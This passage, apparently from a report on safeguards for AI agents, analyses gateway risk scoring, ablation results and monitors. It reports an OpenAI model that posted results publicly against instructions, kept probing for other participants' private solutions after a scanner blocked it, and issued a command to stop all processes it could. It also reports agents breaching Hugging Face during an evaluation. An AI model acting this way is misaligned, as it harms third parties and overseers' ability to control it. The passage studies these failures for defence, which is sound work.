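A direct test would be to repeat the runs with the trust thresholds set to zero and everything else unchanged. Attacks might succeed more often, because an agent could keep trying after several refusals. Agents might also complete more tasks, because a false alarm would no longer make them lose permissions. AgentCap's developers could start by counting how many logged denials were recorded as due to low trust.

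ClawSentry calculates a risk score for each call:

S = (0.40 × max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + 0.25 × D₄ + 0.15 × D₅) × (1 + 0.70 × D₆/3).

D₁ to D₃ measure the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. D₄ is the risk accumulated in the session, D₅ reflects distrust of the agent's context, and D₆ measures signs of injected instructions. With the other terms at zero, a command with a danger of 2 scores 0.8, which counts as medium risk. Strong signs of injection (D₆ = 3) raise that to 1.36, which is high risk. (The example is calculated from the published settings.)

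The score helps determine how closely ClawSentry examines a call, but it doesn't determine the verdict on its own. Fixed rules can decide a call without the score, and a reviewing model can't override serious findings from those rules.

Wang and colleagues removed two other parts of the gateway, one at a time. Without the package review, attack success rose from 12.7% to 23.7%. Without the memory of earlier denials, which helps the gateway recognise retries, attack success rose to 19.3%. These rates correspond to about 7, 14 and 11 successful attacks in fewer than 60 cases each, so chance could explain either increase. They did not test the gateway without the score, its thresholds or the limits on call frequency.

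Yang tested AgentTrust without its session tracker, which looks for dangerous sequences of actions. The error rates did not change, and the median delay fell from 1.8 to 0.2 milliseconds. Each benchmark case contained a single action, so the tracker had no sequences to detect. By contrast, removing the step that rewrites disguised commands in plain form raised the share of harmful actions the rules missed in the larger test from 6.4% to 15.7%.

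Only the RATION experiments tested behavioural thresholds separately, and hard limits accounted for most of the protection in those tests. The behavioural thresholds apply within a single run, so the experiments can't show whether an agent's longer record helps.

### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor in daily use. OpenAI had trained an internal model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

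In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, but the model also published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants in the same public competition had already seen it and used the method, and six later record entries cite it. Only a gate that held the call before publication could have prevented this.

In another case, the model kept looking for a way to reach other participants' private solutions after a scanner blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each action can look acceptable even when the sequence does not.

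It therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can quarantine the session by pausing it and alerting the user, who reviews the run and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Knowing what they asked for helps users judge the run, but they also want the task finished and may approve too readily.

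OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. OpenAI does not report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of runs, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because it timed out. A gate has to act before the outcome is known, so it should rate such a command by the damage the command could do.

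OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. The monitor may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had also retrained the model to remember instructions better and given users a clearer view of its work. The company says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how many there were.

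### The alert before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, on a security incident during a model evaluation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A technical report followed in August.

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble well before the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, which OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

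The activity lasted four and a half days, according to Hugging Face's timeline as summarised in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Constellation Research considers poor visibility into agents' actions the main lesson. That may be true of the breach itself, but the June alert shows that OpenAI already had some visibility. OpenAI lacked a response that would have stopped the evaluation until someone understood the alert.

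In its technical report, OpenAI calls for separate, robust controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a failure in one does not disable the others. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's planned changes include restricting network access during tests, isolating risky projects, increasing monitoring and alerting staff to problems within 30 minutes.

### How fast a decision has to be

OpenAI says in a separate statement that safeguards must work as fast as the agents. The times reported for gates and incidents differ greatly.

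| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| AgentCap's permission checks | under 0.2 milliseconds each |
| AgentTrust's rules | about 2 milliseconds |
| AgentTrust's rules and judge | about 1.5 seconds |
| A person's review of one alarm (assumed earlier) | 5 minutes |
| OpenAI's planned alert to staff | up to 30 minutes |
| Activity in the Hugging Face incident | 4.5 days |
| From the June alert to OpenAI's first public statement | 24 days |

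Automatic checks are fast enough to run before every call, but people are too slow to review each one. Suppose an agent proposes a call every ten seconds and a monitor flags one of them. If the monitor only sends an alert that reaches staff half an hour later, another 180 calls will have run. If it suspends the session first, none of those calls runs, and a slow review only delays the agent's work.

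Even so, an alert within 30 minutes could have helped in the reported cases. The model that published its results needed about an hour to get past its sandbox, so an alert about its early attempts could have reached staff in time. Thirty minutes is also a small fraction of four and a half days. In the Hugging Face case, though, OpenAI had the June alert weeks earlier, so a faster detector alone would not have solved the problem.

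Automatically pausing an evaluation after every alert would have prevented that delay, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work. If alerts were as imprecise as those in Snowflake's review of 610 sessions, where reviewers confirmed 3.4%, about 28 other sessions would stop for each confirmed one. A company could instead cut off only the flagged evaluation's network access, so that the agents could continue any work that needs no outside connection while someone investigates.
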